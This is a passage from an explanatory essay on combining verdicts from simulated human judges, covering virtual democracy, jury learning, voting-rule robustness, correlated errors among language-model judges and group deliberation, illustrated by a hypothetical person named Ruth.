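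The designer should also test the judge on answers withheld from it, including all the answers on some subjects, because it can otherwise succeed by finding a similar question in its data. Park and colleagues checked 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and removed 27 survey questions. For Ruth, the designer could build the judge from her record up to August and test it on her ratings from September and October. Two months of ratings would reveal only a large failure, so the designer would also have to test the method on many other people. The test should measure how well each judge predicts one person's responses across different outcomes, and how well the judges predict differences between people on the same outcome, because a method can do well on the first measure using only what is generally popular.

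The designer should use the same held-out questions to test the model with no personal information, a demographic persona and, where enough real answers exist, a simple regression. If Ruth's twin does no better than the demographic persona, the 500 answers collected from her have not improved the predictions. The twin's answers should also agree more with Ruth's than with those of the model with no personal information.

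Finally, the judges' verdicts should vary about as much as real people's, and the dissent should come from the judges modelled on people who disagree. In the revised results of Park and colleagues, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of the human figure with demographic personas and 87% with interviews and survey answers combined. The right amount of variation is not enough on its own. In Suchecki and Florès' study, Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, but the extra variation mostly followed the personas. Making the replies more random would add dissent, but not specifically among the judges whose real counterparts disagree. To check where the dissent comes from, the designer needs to know which of the modelled people dislike a month of parties, and whether the judges who vote against it are the ones modelled on them.

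## Combining verdicts given separately

Once the judges have passed these checks, the designer needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one. In separate aggregation, the judges never see one another's verdicts, so one judge's mistake can't influence the others. Researchers built such committees before language models could imitate people. They fitted a small statistical model to each participant's choices, then combined the models' votes.

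### Virtual democracy

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors dilemmas and asks which of two groups the car should spare. In all, 1,303,778 visitors made 18,254,285 choices, about 14 each. The system has four steps:

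1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes. Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male athletes it involves.
2. For each voter, find the weights on these features that best explain the voter's choices.
3. Average all the voters' weights into a single summary model.
4. In a new dilemma, select the outcome that the summary model scores highest.

Suppose a voter's weights are 0.4 for each adult spared and 0.7 for each child. Sparing three adults scores 1.2, and sparing one adult and one child scores 1.1. In the model, people's choices are partly random, so the 0.1 difference gives a 54% chance that the voter would spare the three adults.

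The third step is needed because a car has no time to run 1.3 million models. It also makes the choice of voting rule unimportant. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that almost every familiar rule, applied to this kind of summary model, selects the outcome with the highest score. The system therefore averages people's weights and has the strengths and weaknesses of any average.

In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, models learned from 30 choices per voter selected the same winner as the voters' true weights in 84.3% of tests, rising to 92.4% with 100 choices per voter. On the Moral Machine data, the summary model agreed with a vote of the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. These last two figures only measure agreement between models, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in the new dilemmas.

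Fourteen choices are too few to determine 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues believed that much of the resulting noise would cancel, but they did not measure whether it did. They quote an earlier paper's suggestion that individuals' moral mistakes may be "washed out in the aggregate". They also mention later work by Kim and co-authors, who assumed that all the voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's model. This improved predictions, but it also correlates the models. Suppose it lowers each judge's error variance from 1 to 0.6 and raises the correlation between judges' errors from 0.1 to 0.4. The error variance that remains in a very large committee then rises from 0.1 to 0.24, even though each judge is more accurate.

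### Stakeholders' models vote on food donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, used the same approach with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff matched donations to recipients by hand, often choosing whichever match was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The researchers recruited 23 participants: three staff members, six donors, six volunteers and people from eight recipient organisations.

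Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as the driving time and the local poverty rate. A program learned from the answers how much weight the participant gave each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose whichever model, learned or written, represented them better. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the recipients. The Borda count then combines the rankings. With m recipients, each model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero.

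Lee and colleagues tested the models on 50 new questions per participant. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models matched 83% of answers on average (range 56% to 94%), compared with 78% for the handwritten rules. One man kept his own rule, which matched 76% of his answers, even though the learned model matched 90%. He thought that principles should determine policy, rather than case-by-case judgments. If he was right, the learned model was better at predicting judgments that should not determine policy.

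On average, participants chose to give 46% of the vote to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, so each of the three staff members has about 15% of the vote. If all 23 models vote, and their errors are independent and equally large, these weights make the committee only about as precise as 12 equally weighted models. That loss of precision may be acceptable in order to give more say to the people who run the service, but a mistake shared by the three staff models would affect nearly half the vote.

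When tested on records of past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers without losing efficiency. This is good evidence for the policy, but it does not show that the participants themselves would have produced the same combined ranking.

### Which voting rules survive prediction errors

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true ones. In their noise model, the probability of predicting a particular ranking for a voter is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs ordered differently from the voter's true ranking and φ is a noise level between 0 and 1. With three outcomes to rank and φ = 0.5, the prediction is entirely correct 38% of the time and reversed 5%.

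Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda count is robust to this noise. If one option's average score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as voters are added. In simulations with 100 voters whose true rankings of 40 options clustered around a single order, the errors never reversed a pair when φ was 0.3 or less. At higher noise levels, reversals quickly became rarer as the gap between the options grew.

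They also prove that a large family of rival rules lacks this robustness, namely those that return the order produced by head-to-head majority votes whenever that order is consistent. We can add numbers to the example in their proof. Suppose that 100 people rank ten plans for a month. 55 put the project first and the parties second, while 45 put the parties first and the project last, so a majority prefers the project. With φ = 0.25, a prediction reverses a voter's top two plans 20% of the time, so about 11 of the 55 predicted rankings put the parties above the project. Almost none of the other 45 reverse the pair, because the two plans are at opposite ends of the ranking. The predicted vote is therefore 56 to 44 for the parties, and adding voters in the same proportions makes this wrong result more certain. Independent errors may not cancel when they are more likely in one direction than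 in the other.

Under the Borda count, the parties win this example by 845 points to 495 on the true rankings, and they still win when the rankings contain prediction errors. Robustness here means that a rule tends to return the same result it would have returned without errors. A designer who believes that the majority of 55 should prevail would therefore consider Borda's result wrong, even though it is stable.

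The guarantee for Borda also depends on independence. Kahng and colleagues draw each voter's predicted ranking separately, and their proof multiplies the voters' error probabilities, which is valid only if the errors are independent. The food-donation system shows how voters can share errors. Stakeholders had said that how fast an organisation can hand out food matters, but the models' eight factors do not include it. Any error caused by this omission can affect every participant's ranking of the same organisations.

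Another weakness of Borda, unrelated to prediction, is that removing losing options can change the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which this happens when two of five options are removed. Whoever draws up the list of plans for Ruth could therefore influence the result by adding plans that nobody will choose.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) later extended the theory by bounding the error in Borda scores estimated from a sample of people. The bound falls roughly with the square root of the number of people, while asking each person more questions helps only up to a point. This result, too, assumes that the people are drawn independently. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) questions the framework by instead judging rules on how much total welfare they can lose because votes reveal little about how strongly people feel. By this criterion, the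 paper's guarantee is the same for Borda as for Copeland's rule, which follows pairwise majorities, so the case for Borda is specific to prediction errors.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also uses the Moral Machine data, but it fits one model to each country and has the models evaluate whole policies instead of single dilemmas. Fitting by country gives each model far more data but merges the disagreements within a country before any vote. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes the more basic objection that participation based on individual preferences may hinder distributive justice, using the assignment of pupils to schools as its case. Even a perfect model of how a parent chooses between two bad schools would not show that the parent rejects both.

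### Jury learning

In virtual democracy, the voters are the people who supplied the data, whereas *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user of the system decide who votes. The researchers studied whether online comments are toxic, using 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier learns from the combined ratings, so it mostly reproduces the view of the largest group.

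Jury learning instead predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. It combines a language model, which represents the comment's text, with a recommender system like those that predict which films a customer will enjoy. The recommender represents each annotator by the groups they belong to and their past ratings. The user specifies a jury, typically of 12 people, such as six women and six men. The system draws many matching juries, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and reports the median of those averages. It also reports how often the juries disagreed and can find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

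On comments outside its training data, the system's predictions differed from an annotator's actual rating by 0.61 points on average. The error was 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for every annotator, and 0.81 for a version that used only the annotators' demographic groups. Individual histories improved predictions more than demographics did. Among the racial groups tested, modelling individuals improved predictions most for Black annotators, reducing the error from 1.12 to 0.65. For juries of ten real annotators, the average predicted rating was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

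If the errors of ten jurors were unbiased and independent, averaging would reduce an error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The actual error was 0.27, which implies a correlation of about 0.1 under the formula for correlated judges and makes the ten jurors equivalent to about five independent ones. This estimate is rough because it treats any constant bias as correlation and because the two errors come from different sets of comments. The correlation between the models' mistakes may also be higher, since part of each error comes from the annotator's own inconsistency, which is largely independent of other annotators' inconsistency.

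Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse the designs of 16. Compared with the original dataset, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. That figure shows how often the choice of jury matters, but the changes are corrections only if the moderators chose the right people.

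Taking the median over many juries protects against an unlucky draw of jurors and against bad predictions for a few of them. Gordon and colleagues warn that it is less effective against systematic errors that affect most or all jurors. The reported rate of disagreement has the same limitation. If the language model fails to detect sarcasm, all the juries will make the same mistake, and the system will report near-unanimity.

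Jury learning needs about 20 ratings from each juror on the specific task. Language models have since loosened this requirement. Joon Sung Park's simulated judges, which are based on interviews, can answer questions on many subjects. Leike's simulated mini-publics would add discussion before the vote.

### Seven judges and three months

A small example shows how the rules differ. Seven people consider three plans for a month: parties, the hard project, and quiet evenings. Each person has a simulated judge, and for now every judge returns exactly the rating its person would give.

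| Plan | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Project | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Quiet | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The mean and median combine the ratings directly. Majority voting counts first choices, and Borda gives two points for a first place and one for a second. The last rule selects the plan whose lowest rating is highest, which protects the worst-off judge. The next table gives each rule's winner, followed by the rule's scores for parties, project and quiet, in that order.

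| Rule | Accurate judges | G wildly wrong | All overrate parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Project (5.6, 6.9, 5.9) | Parties (6.4, 5.7, 5.1) | Parties (8.6, 6.9, 5.9) |
| Median | Project (6, 7, 6) | Project (6, 7, 5) | Parties (9, 7, 6) |
| Majority | Project (1, 5, 1) | Project (2, 4, 1) | Parties (5, 1, 1) |
| Borda | Project (5, 11, 5) | Project (7, 9, 5) | Parties (12, 6, 3) |
| Worst-off judge | Quiet (4, 3, 5) | Parties (4, 0, 1) | Parties (7, 3, 5) |

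With accurate judges, four of the rules select the project. The fifth selects the quiet month because E would be miserable on the project. The rules reflect different views of how much one person's unhappiness should count, so neither answer is an error.

In the second case, judge G malfunctions and rates the parties 10, the project 0 and the quiet month 1. This changes the winner under the mean and under the rule that protects the worst-off, which in effect lets any judge veto a plan. The median rating of the project stays at 7. Even if three of the seven judges were wildly wrong, the median would stay within the range of the other four judges' ratings. Majority voting and Borda also keep the project in first place, though by smaller margins.

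But Borda discards the size of the differences between ratings, which is useful when the ratings are good. In simulations of groups choosing which projects to fund, *A knapsack for collective decision-making* (2024) found that Borda did worst of all the methods in one setting, and beat the mean in part of that setting only when the groups' errors were four times as large. The median treats a low rating from a broken judge the same as one from an unhappy person. If E would really rate the project 0 instead of 3, the project's median would still be 7. Algorithms that estimate each judge's reliability are meant to separate these cases, but they can also misclassify dissent as error.

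In the third case, G works properly again, but all seven judges rate the parties 3 points too high, as they might if the model simulating them treated laughter as lasting enjoyment. Every rule now selects the parties, because the error affects one plan more than the others. Adding one point to every rating would leave all five winners unchanged, although it could still cause errors in a system that acts only when a plan scores above some threshold.

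No rule that uses only the ratings would help in the third case. Seven people who really did like parties 3 points more would produce the same ratings, so the rule would have to give both groups the same answer, and for this second group the parties would be the right choice under all five rules. To tell the groups apart, the designer has to ask some of the seven people what they actually think of the parties.

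## Measuring how many independent judges a committee contains

Asking some of the seven people about the parties would expose the error that all their judges share. If the designer asks about many outcomes, the answers also show how strongly the judges' errors are correlated, and so how many independent judges the committee is worth. The measurement has five steps:

1. Collect real verdicts on a sample of the kind of outcome that the committee will judge, and keep them out of the judges' data.
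2. Have each simulated judge rate the same outcomes separately, then subtract the real verdict from its rating. If the verdicts are yes or no, record 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
3. Calculate the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. The average over all pairs is r.
4. Convert r into the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Report the judges' average error too, because a correlation doesn't detect constant bias.
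5. Do the same for an equal number of real people who judge the same outcomes.

The last step matters because some outcomes mislead almost everyone, so real people's errors are correlated too. Only a much higher correlation among the simulated judges' errors points to a fault in how the designer built the committee.

Suppose Ruth says afterwards whether each of 20 evenings was good. Three simulated judges predict her answers, and each is wrong about four evenings.

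| Evening | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 6 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 7 to 20 | right | right | right | right |

If two judges have the same error rate p and are both wrong in a share s of cases, their error correlation is (s − p²) / (p(1 − p)). Here p is 0.2. A and B are both wrong on three of the 20 evenings, as are A and C, so the correlation for each pair is (0.15 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.69. B and C are both wrong on two, so their correlation is 0.38. The average is 0.58, which makes the three judges equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.58), or about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority is right on 80% of evenings, no better than each judge alone. The majority of three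 independent judges with the same accuracy would be right 90% of the time.

Now suppose Ruth's sister, a friend and a colleague predict the same evenings. Each is also wrong about four evenings, but any two share only one mistake, on a different evening for each pair. The correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.06, so the three are equivalent to 2.7 independent judges. Their majority is wrong about only three evenings.

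Noise in the real verdicts can make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are. If the designer scores every judge against Ruth's answers, a careless answer from her counts as the same error for all of them. Suppose each judge's error variance is 1, the true correlation between their errors is 0.1, and her answers contain random noise with a variance of 0.5. The measured correlation is then (0.1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.4. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, saw this effect in a panel of language models. One measure of the panel's effective size fell from 4.2 to 3.4 when they used five human answers per question as the reference instead of 100.

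The designer will instead underestimate the correlation if the target is a population's verdict and each judge is scored against the person it models. Each person's noise then affects only one judge, so the measured correlation falls to 0.1 / 1.5 = 0.07. In both cases, the designer can estimate the noise by asking people the same questions twice, then subtract it.

### Nine models and two effective votes

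*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the fullest published measurement of this kind. It covers nine language models from seven families: two versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 4, plus Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The questions came from three datasets in which 100 people had answered every question. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses.

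Kohli took 1,000 questions from each dataset, split equally among those with low, moderate and high disagreement among people. Kohli counted a model's answer as wrong if it differed from the most common human answer.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation between models | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective number, ten people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
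| Accuracy of the models' majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority accuracy predicted under independence | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The prediction in the last row comes from a simulation. Kohli recorded how often each model gave each answer, depending on which answer was correct and how much the question divided people. The simulation then drew the nine votes independently from these frequencies, 10,000 times per question. It therefore allows for some questions being harder for everyone, but these differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on MNLI, or 13.5% when the questions were divided more finely.

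On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 questions; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent. Requiring judges to be unanimous before a system acts would therefore protect against errors much less than the number of judges suggests.

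The panel did remove some error. Its nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, a gain of 4.5 points. The majority vote did not clearly beat the best model on any dataset, although identifying the best model requires knowing the right answers.

Kohli simulated the human panel by drawing ten answers to each question from the distribution of the 100 human answers, without following individuals from one question to the next. The simulated panellists' answers can therefore be correlated only because some questions divide people more than others, and on MNLI the correlation is about 0.08. This is a reasonable estimate for strangers picked at random from the annotators, but ten friends might be much more alike. The test also favours people, because a mistake that most of them make counts as the correct answer. The extra person on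 the human panel makes little difference, since nine people would still be worth about 5.5 independent judges.

Some of the models' supposed errors may reflect real differences in how people read a sentence. Of the 51 questions that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third where people disagreed most, and on 22 of them fewer than half of the people had given the answer labelled correct. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

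Changing the setup had little effect on the effective number of judges. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the possible answers and adding randomness to the replies all left it between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered it to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, the nine models were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

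The estimate settled after 200 to 300 questions, which gives a rough idea of how many real verdicts a designer needs. Ruth can't live through 200 months to provide them, so the designer would have to use shorter outcomes, such as evenings, or test the same kind of committee on many other people.

### Why reliability weights closed little of the gap

If some judges are better than others, giving them more weight should help, but they have to be identified without knowing the right answers. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for this in 1979. It starts from provisional answers, such as those of the majority, and estimates for each judge how often they give each possible answer when a given provisional answer is correct. It then uses these estimates to weight the judges and produce new provisional answers, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. A judge who often confuses two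 answers therefore gets less weight in the choice between them.

The method assumes that judges err independently given the correct answer, and it can fail badly when they don't. Suppose three of five judges always give identical answers, which are right 70% of the time, and the other two err independently and are each right 80% of the time. The three always form the majority, so the method treats their answers as correct and estimates their accuracy at 100%. The other two each agree with them only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), so the method estimates the better judges' accuracy at 62%. The final verdict is right 70% of the time, and repeating the steps doesn't improve it.

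In Kohli's tests, the Dawid–Skene method lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent models. Weighting models by their accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers to some questions, added at most 0.2 points on any dataset. A third method used the measured correlations to give less weight to models that duplicated one another. It closed 21% of the gap on the chatbot replies but was less accurate than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

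No weighting could have produced the right answer to the 51 questions that every model got wrong. At least one model was right on many other questions, but fixed weights help only if the same models tend to be right when the majority is wrong.

### More judges and other kinds of judge

Li and colleagues tested 32 models on questions from the same three datasets and found, using the same formula, that the panel was equivalent to only 1.97 to 2.23 independent judges. They also measured how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the full spread of human answers as accurately as the panel did. This is a better test for a committee that represents a population, because it doesn't count minority answers as errors. The panel was equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three datasets, and to 1.5 on a separate set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. On the three original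 datasets, even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to no more than about four people.

Constant bias accounted for at most 11% of the panel's error on those three datasets. Most of the error varied from question to question, so subtracting a fixed amount from every verdict would have removed little of it.

Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models, then replaced one or two members with less accurate models whose errors were less similar. This improved accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, though they chose the replacements on the same questions they used to measure the gain. The result fits an earlier finding in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

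A judge built on different principles may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. All five judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts against a list of criteria. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. No jury that took the median of several judges' ratings was clearly more accurate than the best single judge.

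On six of the seven datasets with graded ratings, Jev and all three language models also gave lower average ratings than people did, a bias that the error correlation would not reflect. However, most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters disagreed.

Juries of small models have done no better. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested how well 16 models judged whether answers to mathematical, scientific and general reasoning problems were correct. They formed all ten possible juries of three from the best five models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%.

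A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping, 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, yet together they were more accurate than any single judge. Their average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Family diversity therefore mattered more there than in the nine-model study, where the corresponding figures were about 0.44 and 0.39.

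These results mostly concern right and wrong answers, but numerical judgments show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

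*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the sources of such errors by asking 15 models to estimate quantities many times. One model's repeated answers to each question varied independently around its typical error, with correlations close to zero. The typical errors correlated at about 0.65 between models, after allowing for a few extreme questions, so even averaging different models removes only part of them.

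### Personas and digital twins

Nearly all the judges in these studies are different models answering without personas. Ruth's committee would more likely consist of many personas or digital twins on one model, and no published study appears to report how strongly such judges' errors correlate when they judge what people value. Personas on one model share its training and its assumptions about people, so their errors may well be more correlated than those of nine different models. But their data about different people could also make their errors less correlated, and we would need measurements to know which effect is stronger.

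The nearest measurement comes from a factual task. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had one model, GPT-5.5 Chat, play a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. Each judged whether a text supported a claim, over 1,950 examples from six datasets. Their errors correlated at 0.52 between sceptic and advocate, 0.65 between sceptic and expert, and 0.86 between advocate and expert. With an average correlation of 0.67, the three are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1.5.

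These figures varied widely between datasets. The sceptic's and the advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.98 on one dataset and only 0.29 on another, so on some tasks different instructions can make the errors of two judges running on the same model less correlated. The personas also exchanged arguments, and Ji doesn't specify whether the correlations come from their verdicts before or after the exchange. If they come from the later verdicts, the discussion may have made the errors more alike. A role such as "sceptic" is also very different from a model of a particular person.

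Other studies of personas measure related quantities that can't replace the error correlation. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that personas substantially widened the range of opinions that seven models expressed. When the researchers divided 20 personas into four groups, roughly three quarters of the kinds of opinion in each group appeared in no other. But diverse opinions can still err in the same direction relative to what people really think. Laddha and colleagues found that one strong model's accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points across six personas, but personas with nearly equal accuracy can make the same mistakes or different ones.

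Studies of digital twins usually compare each twin with the person it models. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the typical correlation between twins' and people's answers was only 0.03 across 12 experimental comparisons. Twins that predict individuals this badly could have strongly correlated errors or nearly independent ones. One model in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) answered 2 on a survey item in 552 of 560 replies, whichever person it was meant to represent, while the real people averaged 2.07. If these judges formed a committee to predict Ruth's answer to that item, they would nearly always make the same error, even though their combined answer would be almost exactly right as an estimate of the group's average.

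Researchers may already have suitable data. Peng and colleagues, for instance, collected answers from both people and their twins on 164 outcomes. For two people who took part in the same studies, researchers could put the outcomes on a common scale, subtract each person's answers from their twin's, and correlate the two sets of errors.

The designer of a new committee could also run the same personas on two or more models. If two personas on one model make more similar errors than one persona does on two models, the model is the larger source of shared error, and adding a second model should help more than adding personas. If the reverse is true, the designer should look first at the personas' data and how it was collected.

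## How discussion changes the judgments of real groups

Averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share, so a designer might hope that judges who talk to one another will correct some of them. Suppose Ruth's sister, a friend and a colleague are deciding whether the month of parties would suit her. The sister remembers a winter when Ruth never had an evening alone, and how badly it ended. If the three talk before voting, that memory can affect all their votes instead of only the sister's. If the colleague argues that Ruth must hate the project because she swears at it, the friend can reply that Ruth swears at everything she cares about. Having to explain a view aloud may also lead any of them to reconsider it.

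Discussion can also do harm if the other two defer to the sister, because all three votes then reflect her opinion, including her mistakes. Discussion can therefore reduce an error that everyone began with while making the remaining errors more correlated. Experiments on real groups have found both effects.

### Seeing other people's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested a very mild form of influence. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each student six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's earlier estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. The researchers paid students for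 accuracy but not for agreement.

When students could see others' estimates, the spread of answers narrowed sharply and the students became more confident, but the group's collective estimate became little or no more accurate. The true value also lay closer to the edge of the range, so an observer had to include about two more of the 12 estimates to bracket it than when students couldn't see others' estimates.

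By the diversity prediction theorem, if a group's diversity falls and its collective error stays the same, its members' average error must have fallen. The students learned from one another, but the average of their original answers already included what they learned. If three people answer 2, 5 and 11, their average is 6. If each then moves halfway towards 6, they answer 4, 5.5 and 8.5, and the average is still 6. Copying doesn't make the average less accurate when everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it. But it narrows the spread, which would otherwise have warned that the average might be wrong. This matters for any system that acts only when its judges agree.

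### Who listens to whom

Copying affects the average when some people's opinions spread further than others'. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, placed people in online networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal. Participants answered alone, then revised twice after seeing their neighbours' average answer. In 13 networks, everyone had four neighbours. In another 13, one person was connected to all the others, who were connected only to that person. In eight control groups, people revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

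The table shows the error of each group's average, in standard deviations of people's first answers.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, centre's estimate on the truth's side of the average | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, centre's estimate on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No social information | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The average answer improved in 12 of the 13 networks where everyone had four neighbours, even though the spread of answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55. This is probably because people with larger errors tended to revise their answers more, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours' answers, so the average moved towards the answers of the more accurate people. In a star network, the result depended on the person at the centre. It would have been difficult to choose a reliable person for that position in advance, since accuracy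 on one kind of question had a correlation of only 0.03 to 0.04 with accuracy on another.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls this concentration of influence the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that if most people start out wrong in the same direction, influence can draw their estimates closer together around the wrong answer.

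### Exchanging reasons in small groups

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 5,180 audience members at an event in Buenos Aires. Working alone, they first answered eight general-knowledge questions, including the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute per question. Finally, everyone answered all eight again in private. The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people.

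The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. Averaging 1,400 estimates cancels nearly all of the errors particular to each person, so most of the remaining error must be shared, and thousands more separate estimates would not reduce it. Discussion reduced this shared error, since the groups' answers were less biased than the plain averages of their members' first estimates.

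Averages improved by less than 3% on the four questions that nobody discussed, so answering a second time doesn't explain the improvement on the discussed questions. The groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. In a repeat of the experiment, 100 students rated possible accounts of how they had reached agreement, and gave the highest rating to "We shared arguments and reasoned together". People may flatter themselves about how they reach agreement, so the comparison with undiscussed questions is stronger evidence, though it can't show what in the conversation helped.

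Averages of the private estimates people revised after discussion were more accurate overall than averages of the groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question. Discussion had brought estimates closer together within each group but moved the groups further apart. Taking one person from each of many groups therefore worked better than taking everyone from a few, reducing error by a further 26% on average. The average of five revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium's first estimates. However, each of those five people had talked to four others, so their estimates drew on what 25 people knew.

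Sharing numbers alone can improve a group's average, as it did in Becker and colleagues' networks. The experiments discussed here don't establish whether sharing reasons works better, because they used different questions and measured accuracy differently, and none of them compared reasons with bare numbers on the same questions.

### Juries and questions without an answer key

Jurors who set punitive damages must decide how much a defendant deserves to pay, a value judgment with no recorded answer to check against. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries drawn from over 3,000 jury-eligible people. Each juror gave a judgment before deliberating, and the juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' earlier judgments. Using that median as the award would have avoided the shift, since the shift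 is measured from it. Averaging the awards of many juries would preserve the shift, because the juries tended to move in the same direction.

The researchers attribute the shift to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. *Deliberating about Dollars* found that when jurors instead rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Discussion could similarly turn a panel's slight lean towards Ruth's parties into strong support for them.

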